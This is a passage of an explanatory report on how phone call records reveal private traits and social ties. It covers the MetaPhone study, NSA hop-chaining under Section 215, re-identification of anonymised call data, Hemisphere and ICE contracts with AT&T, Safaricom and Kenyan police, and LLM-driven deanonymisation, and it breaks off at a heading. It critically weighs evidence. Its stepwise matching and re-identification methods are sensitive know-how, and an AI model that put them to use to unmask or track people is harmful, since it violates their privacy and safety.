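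Religion was the one trait that Mutchler's team could check against Facebook. The team assumed that people belonged to the religion whose organizations they called most, and was right for 11 of the 15 people it could test. With so few people, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nine-tenths. The team also didn't compare the method with guessing the most common religion every time, which might do nearly as well.

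Patterns of calls gave more detail. One participant talked at length with cardiologists, received calls from a pharmacy, and made short calls to a hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. Another made several calls to a shop specialising in AR semiautomatic rifles and spoke at length with customer service at a company that makes them. Public sources corroborated the heart condition and the gun ownership. Three other patterns pointed to multiple sclerosis, growing marijuana and an abortion. The researchers did not contact these participants to confirm this, because the topics were too sensitive.

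The researchers confirmed both inferences they checked, but they had chosen the five cases because the patterns were striking. This is good evidence that call records sometimes reveal a diagnosis, but it doesn't show how often a program that searched everyone's records for such patterns would be wrong. The researchers also estimated where people lived by identifying the businesses those people called and taking the middle of the largest cluster. Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* (2016) reports that this estimate matched the city on Facebook for 57% of participants.

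The researchers called their dataset "small and unrepresentative" (quoted in Boing Boing, 2016). The volunteers all had Android phones and had chosen to join a study of surveillance. The percentages in the table are therefore uncertain for the general public, but the sample is unlikely to explain the partner result. The researchers had only months of records for each person, whereas phone companies have years, so in that respect the study probably understates what a company or agency could infer.

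### How many people two hops reach

Under the NSA's phone-records programme, analysts started from a suspect's number, the *seed*, and could collect the records of everyone within a fixed number of hops, or steps of contact. If everyone has d contacts, a common estimate is that h hops give access to about dʰ people's records. With 40 contacts each, that is 1,600 people for two hops and 64,000 for three.

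A *MetaPhone* post by Mutchler (2013) on the NSA's three hops explained why this estimate is too low. Over 90% of participants belonged to a single connected network because they had called the same numbers, even though only one pair had ever called each other. The number they most often shared was T-Mobile's voicemail, which alone connected 17.5% of them. If a suspect uses that voicemail, the first hop leads to the voicemail number and the second to everyone else who has called it, potentially tens of millions of people. Telephone spammers and the small set of numbers that Skype used for its customers' outgoing calls had the same effect.

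The logs did not include the records of most people the participants had called, so the researchers had to simulate three-hop paths. Each run started from a random participant. For each of that participant's contacts whose records were missing, there was a 50% chance that the program would replace the contact with another random participant and continue from there through the widely shared numbers. Over 10,000 runs, three hops consistently reached a majority of the participants.

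The final study extrapolated to the whole country. According to Chicago Policy Review, the rules until 2013 gave analysts legal access to the records of most of the US population. Under a later proposal, one seed still led to about 25,000 people, with two hops, 18 months of records and the nationwide shared numbers removed. Akpan gives 20 million for three hops, presumably also without the shared numbers.

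Even without the shared numbers, 25,000 is about 16 times the simple estimate of 1,600, probably because local businesses and very sociable people also have far more than 40 contacts. If ten of the 25,000 were involved in the suspect's plans, a person picked at random would have a 1 in 2,500 chance of being one of them. The figure is an estimate of what the law allowed, though, extrapolated from a few hundred volunteers. Mutchler noted that NSA technicians may have identified and ignored widely shared numbers, although the court opinions did not seem to require it.

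### Finding the same person again without a name or number

Directories can't be used to identify people if a company replaces each phone number with a random code before sharing its records. Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022) showed in *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time* that people can still be identified by their habits, although companies and researchers commonly treat such data as anonymous.

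The study used 35 weeks of call and text records from 43,606 subscribers of one mobile carrier, with the first 15 weeks as the anonymous dataset. The researchers assumed that an attacker also had one later week of records for a known person, say Ann, and wanted to find her among the 43,606. The codes did not help, because every record used different ones.

First, a program summarises each person's week in a set of measurements, such as how many people they called and what percentage of their contacts made up 80% of their calls and texts. A neural network then combines Ann's measurements with a weighted average of her contacts' measurements, and learns which contacts should count for more. The result is a list of numbers, her *profile*. Training pushes profiles of the same person from different weeks closer together and profiles of different people further apart, by minimising this quantity:

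$$\ell = \max\left(0,\ \lVert h - h^{+}\rVert - \lVert h - h^{-}\rVert + \lambda\right)$$

Here h and h⁺ are Ann's profiles from two different weeks, h⁻ is somebody else's profile, and the bars stand for the distance between two profiles. The researchers want h⁻ to be farther from h than h⁺ is, by at least the margin λ. Suppose λ is 0.2, Ann's two profiles are 0.5 apart, and Ben's profile is 0.6 from h. The result is 0.1, so training adjusts the network. If Ben's profile were at least 0.7 away instead, the result would be zero and this example would not change the network. To find Ann, the attacker looks for the profile in the anonymous data that is closest to hers.

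The table shows how often this worked when the attacker's week of records came right after the anonymous data:

| What the attacker had for that week | Closest match was right | Right person in top 10 | Right person in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own calls and texts | 14.7% | 34.7% | 61.9% |
| Also those of their contacts | 52.4% | 77.2% | 92.4% |
| Also those of their contacts' contacts | 56.7% | 81.7% | 94.6% |

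A random guess would be right once in 43,606 tries, so even 14.7% is about 6,400 times better than chance. Peculiarities of one carrier's customers could not plausibly explain that. After 20 weeks, the attack still identified 24.3% of people using their contacts' records, and 5.8% using only their own. It also did better with more weeks of Ann's records, identifying 66.0% of people with 16 weeks and a majority vote among the weekly matches.

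### Why removing names does not protect a network

People can be recognised by how they use their phones, even when their names are removed. Suppose a company gives every customer a new code on the first of each month, so that nobody can follow one person for long. Ann's March and April records then have no code in common. But in both months she texts the same number of people, spreads her calls among them in much the same way, and has one contact who is on the phone all day. Anyone who knows which April record is hers can therefore find the March one and see a second month of her contacts. Creţu and colleagues mention that the organisers of a research competition called D4D changed the codes every two weeks in the phone data released for it.

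People seem to be recognisable because of their routines. The attack did noticeably worse in four of the later weeks, all of which contained a national holiday. People who made more calls and texts, or who spread them more evenly among their contacts, were easier to find, while the length of their calls made no difference. In a separate test, the attack worked about as well on people and weeks missing from its training data (61.5%) as on people it had trained on (62.2%).

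The table also suggests that releasing only each person's own calls, without showing how their contacts behaved, would be a partial defence. It would cut the success rate from 52% to 15%, because most of the risk comes from the records of the people around Ann. But such a dataset would be useless to anyone who wanted to study the network.

Creţu and colleagues also tested their method on 587 university students whose phones had recorded over Bluetooth which other phones were nearby, the same kind of data that contact-tracing apps collected during the COVID-19 pandemic. Using only each student's own encounters over the four weeks of data, the attack picked the right student 26.4% of the time and had the right one in its top ten 60.1% of the time. The 26.4% success rate is higher than the 14.7% for phone records, but the group was much smaller, and the attack did only about 155 times better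 than guessing, compared with 6,400 times for phone records.

### From 43,606 people to a country

The attack becomes harder as the number of candidates grows, so a method can have a good AUC and still rarely identify the right person. Creţu and colleagues rebuilt a 2014 method for comparison. It had an AUC of 0.868 for judging whether two records belonged to the same person, but it found the right person only 0.3% of the time. The new method had an AUC of 0.998. When the researchers gave the older method their own measurements of behaviour, it recognised 82% of true matches and wrongly accepted 5% of false ones. With 43,605 wrong candidates, that 5% is about 2,180 people, and this improved version ranked the right person first only 8.3% of the time.

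Creţu and colleagues reported that their accuracy fell only slowly as the dataset grew. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, published in January 2025, fitted a curve to their results for the version that uses only a person's own contacts, and found that success drops quickly once there are more than 100 to 1,000 candidates. The two findings are compatible because this version's accuracy was already down to about 15% among 43,606 people, which left little room for it to fall further. On a whole country's phone records, it would probably identify only people with unusual habits. The version that includes the contacts' records starts from a much higher rate, so the curve is of little use for predicting how it would do on a whole country.

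The test also assumed that the person was in the anonymous dataset. If Ann used another carrier, the program would still return the closest profile, which would belong to a stranger. Even in this favourable test, an attacker who trusted every closest match would be wrong about half the time. An attacker who checked the ten closest candidates against other information would do better.

That kind of checking is getting cheaper. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026) tested AI agents that searched the web to identify people from location traces without names. The agents correctly named 18 of 43 people, at an average of $2.24 and 17 minutes per target, or about $5 per correct name. Location traces reveal homes and workplaces, which call records usually don't, so an agent would probably do worse with calls alone. But if an attack on phone records had narrowed the search for Ann to ten candidates,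 anyone seriously interested in her could easily afford a few dollars to check each one.

### Which ties will fade

Researchers can also use call records to predict whether people will stay in contact. In *Predictors of short-term decay of cell phone contacts* (2011), Raeder, Lizardo and colleagues used eight weeks of 2008 call records from a large carrier outside the United States. They counted a tie from Ann to Ben if she called him at least once in the first four weeks, and counted it as decayed if she did not call him in the next four. The data contained 16.6 million such ties among 4.8 million people, and 43% of the ties decayed.

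The researchers measured 15 features of each tie in the first four weeks and ranked them by information gain, the amount by which knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the outcome. They measured uncertainty by entropy, where p is the share of ties that persist and q the share that decay:

$$H = -p\log_2 p - q\log_2 q$$

If half the ties decayed, H would be 1, its maximum. With 57% persisting and 43% decaying, it is 0.986. The most and least useful features for Ann's tie to Ben were as follows:

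| Feature | Information gain |
|---|---|
| Ann's calls to Ben | 0.179 |
| Share of Ann's calls that went to Ben | 0.133 |
| Ben's calls to Ann | 0.128 |
| When Ann last called Ben | 0.100 |
| When Ann first called Ben | 0.051 |
| Number of contacts they share | 0.024 |
| Number of people Ann calls | 0.002 |

The number of calls alone removes about 18% of the uncertainty about which ties will end. Shared contacts, which are central to forecasting new ties, help little here.

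A decision tree trained on two-thirds of the ties and tested on the rest correctly predicted whether a tie would persist or decay 73.7% of the time. Always predicting persistence would have been right 57% of the time. Of the ties the tree predicted would decay, 68.4% did, and it identified 71.4% of all the ties that decayed. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, did almost as well.

The tree first split ties by whether Ann had called Ben more than three times in the four weeks. If she had, the tie persisted 86% of the time, rising to 91% if one of the calls was recent and falling to 67% if none was. If she had called three times or fewer, the tie decayed 59% of the time, or 67% if Ben never called back. These shares imply that about 36% of ties had more than three calls, and that the first split alone would have been right about 69% of the time. The other 14 features therefore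 added only about five percentage points, so a simple count provided most of the accuracy, as it did with the Enron emails.

The age of a tie mattered less than the volume of calls, but the study could measure age only crudely. It used the date of the first call within the four weeks, so two old friends whose first call in that period came on day 20 looked like new acquaintances. Logistic regression suggested that, other things being equal, a tie whose first call came at the very end of the period had one-tenth the odds of persisting of one whose first call came at the start. Having the last call at the end rather than the start multiplied the odds by almost 19. For a pair who spoke only once, the first call is also the last, so the two effects mostly cancel, and a call at the end makes the odds about 1.9 times as high as a call at the start.

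With millions of ties, chance is not a concern. The main doubt is whether a "decayed" tie means that the relationship ended. Suppose two friends speak once every four weeks on average, at irregular times. They have a 37% chance of not speaking in any given four weeks, even if the friendship hasn't changed. For friends who average three calls in four weeks, the chance is 5%. Some of the 43% are therefore probably ordinary gaps between calls, which would also explain why the number of calls is such a good predictor. Raeder and colleagues thought that very few ties went silent for four weeks and then revived, but they couldn't check this with only eight weeks of data.

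They also left out text messages and all calls to other carriers, and they tested the model on the same eight weeks of data they had trained it on. Messaging apps have since replaced many calls. An analyst who sees two suspects stop calling each other cannot tell from the phone records whether they have quarrelled, moved to an app or started meeting in person.

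## Government analysis of phone records in the United States and Kenya

Raeder and colleagues worked with eight weeks of records from one phone company, while governments can search years of records. In the United States, the NSA, drug investigators and immigration officers have used phone records to find the associates of suspects, and Kenya's police and intelligence services do the same. In every well-documented case, they were looking for contacts that had already taken place. There is little evidence that any of these agencies forecasts who will be in touch with whom, although journalists and campaigners have described some of the tools as predictive.

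### How the NSA followed a suspect's contacts

The NSA began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in October 2001, weeks after the attacks of 11 September. It relied first on presidential orders and then, from May 2006, on orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's requests in secret. Snowden leaked one of the court's orders in June 2013. According to Landau and Lubin (2020), it required the phone company Verizon to hand over call detail records every day for all calls to, from or within the United States.

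The fullest public account of the programme is PCLOB's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The NSA kept the records, which did not include names or cell-tower locations, for five years. Analysts could search them only by starting from a phone number (the "seed") that one of 22 designated officials reasonably suspected, based on specific facts, of being associated with a terrorist group named in the court's orders. For example, an official might approve a number if one intelligence report showed that a person had emailed a known suspect to further a terrorist plan, and another gave that person's phone number.

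The software then followed contacts outwards from the seed for up to three hops. To show how quickly a chain grows, PCLOB assumed that everyone has 75 contacts who appear nowhere else in the chain. One search would then give access to the complete call records of the 5,625 numbers two hops from the seed, and those records would involve more than 420,000 numbers. From late 2012 the court also let the NSA run all its approved seeds automatically and save the results in a database called the corporate store. With about 300 seeds a year, the store would hold records involving over 120 million numbers. The real figure was probably lower, because this estimate assumes that no two chains overlap. Widely shared numbers would increase the total, but NSA technicians could remove them before analysts used the data.

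Analysts with a valid foreign intelligence purpose could search the corporate store for any number, even if they did not suspect its owner of anything. The court did not require the NSA to log those searches.

A second hop can provide information that a list of direct contacts does not. Suppose a suspect, A, often calls D, E and F. If E and F also call each other around the time that one of them speaks to A, while D has no tie to A's other contacts, an investigator would probably look at E and F first. If A calls an unknown number, B, and B calls C, a suspect in another case, B could be an intermediary.

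Chaining retrieves recorded ties, whereas link prediction scores how likely a tie is between two people who have none on record. An analyst who concludes that B carries messages between A and C is making an inference about the past. The NSA has said that it ran no pattern-based searches and that every search of the main database began with a specific number. However, the court let it use the full range of its analytical methods in the corporate store, which would have allowed a link prediction score such as Adamic-Adar. Nobody has shown that the NSA used such a score there, so the idea that it predicted Americans' future contacts from these records is a guess based on what the rules allowed.

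### What two official reviews concluded

After the leak, President Obama appointed five experts, known as the President's Review Group, to examine the NSA's surveillance. The group reported in December 2013 that the NSA had used 288 seeds in 2012. Analysts usually searched two hops from a seed and very rarely three, and the searches produced twelve tips to the FBI. The group concluded that the records had not been essential to preventing attacks and that the government could readily have obtained the same information in time with ordinary court orders. The NSA had already closed a similar programme for internet metadata in 2011 because it produced too little to justify the cost.

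PCLOB came to much the same view a month later, after examining the twelve cases in which the intelligence agencies believed that the phone records had contributed to a success. It classified them as follows, placing some cases in more than one row:

| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no US contacts | 5 |
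| Helped investigators rank leads quickly in an emergency | 4 |
| Arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Showed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Directly helped to discover a plot | 0 |
| Directly helped to disrupt a plot | 0 |

Officials most often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA had intercepted emails in which someone in the United States asked an al-Qaeda courier about mixing explosives, and the FBI traced them to Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver. The bulk phone records produced only one concrete result, a previously unknown number for one of Zazi's accomplices, whom the FBI already knew about from other sources.

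The one unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin of San Diego. In 2007 the NSA told the FBI that his number had been in indirect contact with a Somali number linked to al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group. The FBI had investigated Moalin years before and dropped the case. It reopened the case, and in 2013 he and three other men were convicted of sending the group money. PCLOB thought the FBI might well have noticed Moalin's number anyway, because it had come up in several open investigations. The NSA had started from a specific Somali number it was already tracking, so a targeted search might have found the same connection, though perhaps more slowly.

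Between May 2006 and May 2009, the NSA passed about 2,900 phone numbers to other agencies as leads. The tip about Moalin dates from that period, and no other lead is known to have exposed a suspect the government did not already know about. By that standard, about 1 lead in 2,900 succeeded. This understates the leads' usefulness, because many concerned people already under investigation, and confirming a suspicion has some value too.

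The five cases in which the records showed no US contacts are harder to assess. Such a result can save investigators a great deal of time, but the President's Review Group warned that the NSA held only part of the records of a few phone companies. If the database covered half of all calls, there would be a 50 percent chance that it missed a suspect's only call to the United States.

For two and a half years, the NSA compared incoming phone records with an "alert list" of numbers, almost 90% of which did not meet the required standard of reasonable suspicion. The surveillance court learned of this in 2009. Judge Reggie Walton accepted that the violations were unintentional, but found them so frequent that this safeguard had never worked effectively.

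### The case for keeping the records

Three of PCLOB's five members recommended ending the programme. Rachel Brand, who dissented, argued that it is a mistake to judge a preventive tool by whether it has already stopped an attack. She said the programme's main benefit was having the records ready at once in an emergency, and that the country might not see their full value until it faced another large plot. The other dissenter, Elisebeth Collins Cook, argued that quick searches help investigators concentrate on the people most likely to be dangerous, which can protect everyone else's privacy. But she agreed that the government had not shown that the programme, as designed, justified its risks to privacy.

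According to the Center for Security Policy's *A Critique of the Recommendations*, Michael Morell, a member of the President's Review Group, wrote soon after its report that the programme would probably have prevented the attacks of 2001. The four leaders of the congressional intelligence committees strongly disagreed with the group.

Brand is right that a few quiet years cannot show how useful an archive would be in a crisis, but the subway plot was a crisis of the kind she had in mind. More than 100 agents from the FBI's Denver office worked on it, and PCLOB found no sign that fast searches, five years of records or extra hops had made any difference. The claim about 2001 cannot be tested. Even with the archive, analysts would have needed a number to start from, and with that number they could have requested its records from the phone companies.

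The two sides also judged the harm to privacy differently. Cook wrote that people looked at less than 0.0001% of individuals' information. Out of about 300 million Americans, that is fewer than 300 people, roughly the number of seeds in a year, so the figure probably leaves out the people further along the chains. The majority considered collecting the records harmful in itself, because people who know that the government has a list of their calls may avoid contacting a journalist or an advocacy group.

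### How the collection ended

Congress ended bulk collection with the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015, and the NSA began using the replacement on 30 November 2015. The court had to approve each seed, and the government could obtain records within two hops of it, according to PCLOB. According to PCLOB's later report on the replacement, supporters of the second hop argued that one hop alone might leave investigators with no grounds to pursue an unknown intermediary.

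The new system failed because of errors in the data. The trade publication FCW reported that phone companies sometimes told the NSA that two numbers had been in contact when they had not. If A never called B, B's contacts are not two hops from A, and the NSA had no right to their records. With 75 contacts per person, one false link at the first hop would bring in the records of 75 unconnected people. The NSA stopped using the system in 2019.

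### Hemisphere and replacement phones

A separate system at AT&T held call records going back much further than the NSA's. Under a programme called Hemisphere, the government paid AT&T to place its employees in drug-fighting units, where they searched the company's call records on behalf of federal agents and local detectives. *DEA Hemisphere Fact Sheet* (2023), from EPIC, a privacy group that opposes the programme, describes its successor, Data Analytical Services. A subpoena could retrieve records of calls made from 1987 up to an hour before its approval. EPIC estimates that the database holds more than a trillion records. The true number may be much higher, because Hemisphere added about four billion a day, enough to reach a trillion in about eight months.

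Like the NSA, Hemisphere returned the contacts of a suspect's contacts. According to Criminal Legal News' *DEA's Secret Phone Surveillance Program Hemisphere Sparked Internal Warnings*, investigators could also make an "advanced" request for a phone's location or the number of the phone that had replaced it. Drug dealers often throw phones away to avoid surveillance. According to a police document that Slaughter (2014) obtained, an algorithm analysed the old phone's calling pattern to find the new one.

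The ACLU illustrates the idea with a woman called Alice, who calls Bob twice a day and Carol every Sunday, and will probably keep doing so after she changes phones. AT&T has not published its algorithm, but a simple version might list the numbers that became active around the time Alice's old number went out of use, then score each by how many of her old contacts it calls and how often. As in the Adamic-Adar score, contacts that few people call would have to count for more than contacts that many people call.

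This should be easier than the matching that Creţu and colleagues attempted without phone numbers, because AT&T's analysts can see that the old phone and the new one both call Bob. But if 100,000 phones became active in the area that week and the program wrongly matched just 1 in 10,000, it would return ten strangers along with Alice.

The same method could find other phones a suspect was using at the same time. In this case, no phone goes silent to help narrow the candidates, and EFF, a digital-rights group, notes that the result might belong to an associate with similar calling patterns. The search would be likely to mistake a phone belonging to Alice's sister for one of Alice's own, because both call the same parents and cousins.

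Matching phones means inferring who owns a number now, not predicting a new relationship, and the public descriptions of Hemisphere do not mention any such prediction. There are no public figures on how often the matches were right. Slaughter reports that investigators had to request the same records again through a separate subpoena, a practice known as parallel subpoenaing, to hide their use of Hemisphere. This made errors harder to find, because a defendant who did not know about the algorithm could not challenge its result.

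In correspondence from the DEA (2018), the US drug enforcement agency, one investigator defends the secrecy around Hemisphere. He calls it simply a legal tool, approved by lawyers at AT&T, the Justice Department, the FBI and the DEA, and explains that the police did not want to teach the cartels' lawyers how it worked. He also rejects any comparison with the NSA. One difference is that the government did not hold Hemisphere's records itself. But the NSA needed a suspected link to terrorism before it could search five years of calls, while Hemisphere's users could search decades of calls with a subpoena that no judge had reviewed. Criminal Legal News also reports that the programme drew internal legal warnings for years, which conflicts with the claim that all the lawyers approved.

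### ICE's contract with AT&T

In September 2024 the Biden administration told Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of phone surveillance, that it had stopped funding Hemisphere. On 30 July 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) announced plans to buy a similar service from AT&T without competition, saying that no other company could meet its needs (ICE, 2025). AT&T would supply raw data and analyse it for the Special Operations Unit of Homeland Security Investigations, ICE's investigative branch. Other companies had five days to respond.

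ICE awarded the contract on 29 August for $11,334,499. It can run for up to five years, until August 2030. That is about $2.3 million a year if the sum covers the whole period. ICE released only a redacted version of its justification for awarding the contract without competition, calling the material sensitive for law enforcement.

The contract attracted wider attention in November 2026, when the technology news site 404 Media published *ICE Is Paying AT&T to Dig Through a Mountain of Call Records* (Cox, 2026). According to an internal document that Cox obtained, the purchase gives ICE access to "AT&T's raw data and experienced analysts". The service probably covers people who are not AT&T customers, because the company also connects calls for other phone companies. AT&T replied that it makes the data available under a valid legal order. Experts told Cox that an administrative subpoena,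 which an agency can issue without asking a judge, is enough. They fear that ICE can therefore use the data for almost anything. Cox reports that lawmakers, too, call the arrangement mass surveillance.

AT&T's answer and the experts' criticism are compatible, since a subpoena is a legal order, but AT&T and the experts disagree about whether a subpoena is a sufficient check. The public documents do not make clear what the analysts do for ICE. Cox describes the service as apparently related to Hemisphere, so it may well include matching replacement phones, but this is an inference from the older programme. Nothing made public so far shows AT&T forecasting contacts for ICE.

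### Safaricom and the Kenyan police

Police in Kenya have had much more direct access to phone records. *How Kenyan police use mobile phones to track, capture suspects*, an article in the newspaper Nation, describes a system inside Safaricom, the country's largest phone company. In 2012 Safaricom asked Neural Technologies, a British software firm, to automate police and intelligence services' access to its call records. Safaricom's fraud-detection system already received every record, so the two companies connected the new service to it. A former project manager at Neural Technologies told the newspaper that the firm was also developing a portal for officers in the field, and that privacy laws would have made this impossible in Britain or the United States.

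Kenyan law requires the police to get a court order for call records. Officers and Safaricom employees told Nation that the police can easily get them without one. Safaricom denies this and says that it releases records only when a court order requires it.

Phone records in Kenya show where a phone has been as well as whom it contacted. Mwananchi's *Your phone and surveillance* explains that a network records the nearest mast for every call, message and internet connection, on average about 60 times a day, or about 22,000 times a year for each person.

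The closest thing to prediction in the Kenyan evidence is "Find My Friends", the nickname for a prototype that Neural Technologies was preparing in February 2018. An officer would enter a suspect's number and see the phone's movements on a map. The program would then search Safaricom's data for other phones that moved in the same way and flag their owners as possible associates. The company demonstrated the prototype to the reporters on Safaricom's database.

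The method Nation describes, which the newspaper calls predictive profiling, compares two people's past movements to infer a hidden tie between them. It does not forecast that they will meet. The newspaper does not establish that the police ever used the prototype, nor does it report any test of accuracy. In a city, shared movement is weak evidence of association. If 10,000 phones use the mast near a suspect's home, and 1 in 50 of their owners works near the suspect's workplace, about 200 people would make the same journey every day, most of them strangers to the suspect.

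In *Telecoms, Ubiquitous Surveillance and State Crime* (2026), the independent journalist Namir Shabibi argues that campaigners have concentrated on spyware, which is rare, and neglected phone networks, which can track almost everyone. He discusses tools including link analysis, border monitoring, proximity alarms, and the tracing of phones both live and from past records. He also writes that technology companies now offer to identify suspects predictively and link other people to them. These claims concern the industry as a whole. For Kenya, the documented case is again Neural Technologies and Safaricom, and the study draws on his own earlier journalism about them, so it is not independent confirmation.

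The agencies in the study include Kenya's Directorate of Criminal Investigations, its Anti-Terrorism Police Unit and the National Intelligence Service. According to KICTANet, a Kenyan technology policy network, an earlier investigation by the campaign group Privacy International concluded that the intelligence service appeared to have direct access to phone networks, probably without the operators' knowledge. Privacy International interviewed 32 current or recent officers. It found that agencies used surveillance technology mainly against terrorism, and described the evidence that they used it on politicians and activists as anecdotal.

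### Disappearances and altered records

Shabibi reports that tactical police units and paramilitary forces, including death squads, use phone data to find their targets. The best support for this is testimony about live tracking from an officer in Recce Company, a paramilitary unit. The officer told Nation that Safaricom can locate a phone within a certain radius, and that a sensor then guides the team to within about ten metres. This shows how officers can find somebody they have already chosen, but it is much weaker evidence that a program chose the person by analysing who called whom.

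Two court cases about disappearances involved phone records from Safaricom. Trevor Ndwiga vanished in September 2021 while on bail on terrorism charges. Safaricom certified two sets of records for his phone covering the same period, one placing him on the way to the Somali border and the other in Nairobi. Samuel Dong and Idri Aggrey, South Sudanese critics of their government, were abducted in Nairobi in January 2017. UN experts concluded that South Sudanese intelligence had taken them, probably with Kenyan help, and had very probably executed them. Many of the records that Safaricom gave the court for Dong's phone and a suspect's phone lacked a mast number, and eight entries had mast numbers that appeared to be invented. Two British forensic specialists found the gaps suspicious.

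If somebody altered those records, it would suggest an attempt to hide what happened to the three men, but it would not show that link analysis had picked them out. The South Sudanese government already had an obvious motive for pursuing Dong and Aggrey. Nation says it is not suggesting that Safaricom, its shareholder Vodafone or Neural Technologies was actively complicit in killings.

The accusations grew after the anti-government protests of 2024. Kenya's national human rights commission counted more than 80 abductions and forced disappearances in the months that followed, according to Semafor's *Kenya's Safaricom faces abductions backlash* (2025). The count does not show how the abductors found their victims. Activists accused Safaricom of passing call records and locations to the abductors, and some critics of the government gave up their Safaricom lines. Safaricom denies the allegations,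 according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Safaricom accused of aiding state surveillance & facilitating abductions of government critics* (2025).

Safaricom's data have also played a key part in terrorism convictions, and they can place a police officer at the scene of a crime. In June 2025 Kenya's police watchdog went to court to obtain the call records and movements of people allegedly connected to the killing of the blogger Albert Ojwang, according to Kenya Insights' *Safaricom dragged to court in Ojwang's death probe* (2025). Getting reliable records in such a case may be difficult. Two Kenyan rights groups, KHRC and MUHURI, allege in their *Open letter to Safaricom PLC on alleged breaches of customers' data privacy* that when a court orders the release of records that could implicate the security forces, Safaricom routinely leaves their extraction to police officers attached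 to its own liaison office.

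## Language models as analysts of records about people

The American and Kenyan agencies relied on purpose-built software and staff who knew how to use it. Language models, the general-purpose programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, might make much of that expertise unnecessary. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops Claude, has warned that AI could turn scattered records into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale", as Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* reports. There is strong evidence that language models can do one part of an analyst's work, identifying unnamed people, but much weaker evidence that they can score ties. There is very little public evidence that agencies use them for either task.

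### Cleaning records and building the network

Before language models, analysts had to sort information into categories such as names and phone numbers so that software could compare it. A language model can work directly from reports, transcripts and posts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues used one model to discard uninformative Reddit comments and a second to list details about each writer from the rest. The models refused to summarise 83 of the thousands of users because of inappropriate content. The researchers also cite a system of four cooperating AI agents that extracted personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85% to 92% accuracy.

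These experiments all used text. A phone log is already a table, and a language model can write a short program that turns it into a network. The difficult part is deciding what counts as a tie. If an analyst leaves T-Mobile's voicemail number in the data, millions of strangers will be two hops apart in the network, which will look as tidy as a correct one. None of these experiments tested whether language models make such choices well, so an untrained analyst would be most likely to go wrong at this step without noticing.

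### Naming the person behind an account

Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent descriptions of people and asked it to identify them by searching the web. The subjects were 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages in their profiles. A language model wrote the descriptions by summarising each user's posts, removing names, account names and personal web addresses but keeping details such as employers and interests. The agent identified 226 people correctly (67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and declined to guess for about a quarter, so 90% of its guesses were correct.

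Each search cost $1 to $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct name. Identifying people from location traces with agents cost a similar amount, $5. The researchers claim only that the models do in minutes what might take a skilled investigator hours, not that they find anything the investigator would miss. At these prices, searching for a million people would cost $1 million to $4 million and, at the error rate of the Hacker News test, produce about 74,000 wrong names. An investigator who needed three hours per person would take about 1,500 working years to do the same searches.

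For larger tests the researchers built a program with several stages. One experiment started from the LinkedIn profiles of 987 known people and looked for their accounts among 89,000 Hacker News users:

1. A language model summarises what each person has disclosed.
2. Another model converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar people get similar lists, and the program keeps the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
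3. A cheap model picks the likeliest of the 100 or rejects them all.
4. A stronger model compares the chosen pair and gives a confidence score.

The program reports a match only if the confidence score is above a threshold, which the attacker can lower to get more matches or raise to get more reliable ones. At 99% precision, it found 45.1% of the accounts, compared with 4.4% without the last two stages. An older method, adapted from a well-known attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, found 0.1%, or one person.

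| Task | People to identify | Correctly identified | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a Hacker News user by searching the web | 338 | 67% | 90% |
| Name a scientist from a partly redacted interview | 33 | 27% | 82% |
| Find a known person's Hacker News account | 987 | 45% | 99% |
| Match a Reddit user's comments from before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | about 33% | 99% |
| Match a Reddit user's film comments in different forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% |

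The interviews came from a dataset Anthropic had published, so their subjects really were anonymous. The researchers therefore had to judge the answers themselves, and they regard the 82% as uncertain.

The film test is the closest to communication metadata, because each profile contained only film reviews, and it gave the weakest results. At 90% precision, the program identified 3.1% of the people who had discussed a single film in both places and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more. Language models do well mainly because they can use what people write, and a call log contains no writing. For call records, the neural network that Creţu and colleagues trained on people's habits is still better evidence of what an attacker could do.

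### Why real searches would be less reliable

People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues accept that their tests may overstate how many people an attacker could identify, but they expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over, so that a name would usually be correct in any setting. That conclusion doesn't follow, because precision also depends on how many people the agent identifies correctly. In the Hacker News test, the agent identified 67% of people correctly and 7% incorrectly, which gives 90% precision. If it identified only 10% of more careful people and still named the wrong person for 7%, its precision would be about 57%.

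Precision falls further when the person is not among the candidates at all. The researchers express this as a formula:

$$Precision = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + \pi W + (1-\pi)F}$$

Here π is the share of searches for which a true match exists. Among those searches, R is the share in which the program returns the right person and W the share in which it returns a wrong one. F is the share of searches without a true match in which the program returns a name. Suppose R is 50% and both W and F are 1%. If every search has a true match, 98% of the names returned are right. If only one search in 100 has a true match, 33% are right.

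Lermen and colleagues estimate that their attack would still identify at least 9% of matchable people at 90% precision if only one search in 10,000 had a true match. This is their least secure result. To reach that precision, the program could name a wrong person in no more than about one in a million searches without a match, but they tested only 5,000 such searches. The estimate therefore depends on the program having made no wrong guesses in those 5,000. If the true rate were one in 5,000, only about 4% of the names would be right, yet a test of this size would find no wrong guesses 37% of the time.

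Their results for larger groups are more convincing. At 90% precision, the share of LinkedIn users they could match fell only from 68% among 1,000 candidates to 55% among 89,000. Extending the trend to a million candidates gives about 45%, but no one has tested this.

### Scoring ties

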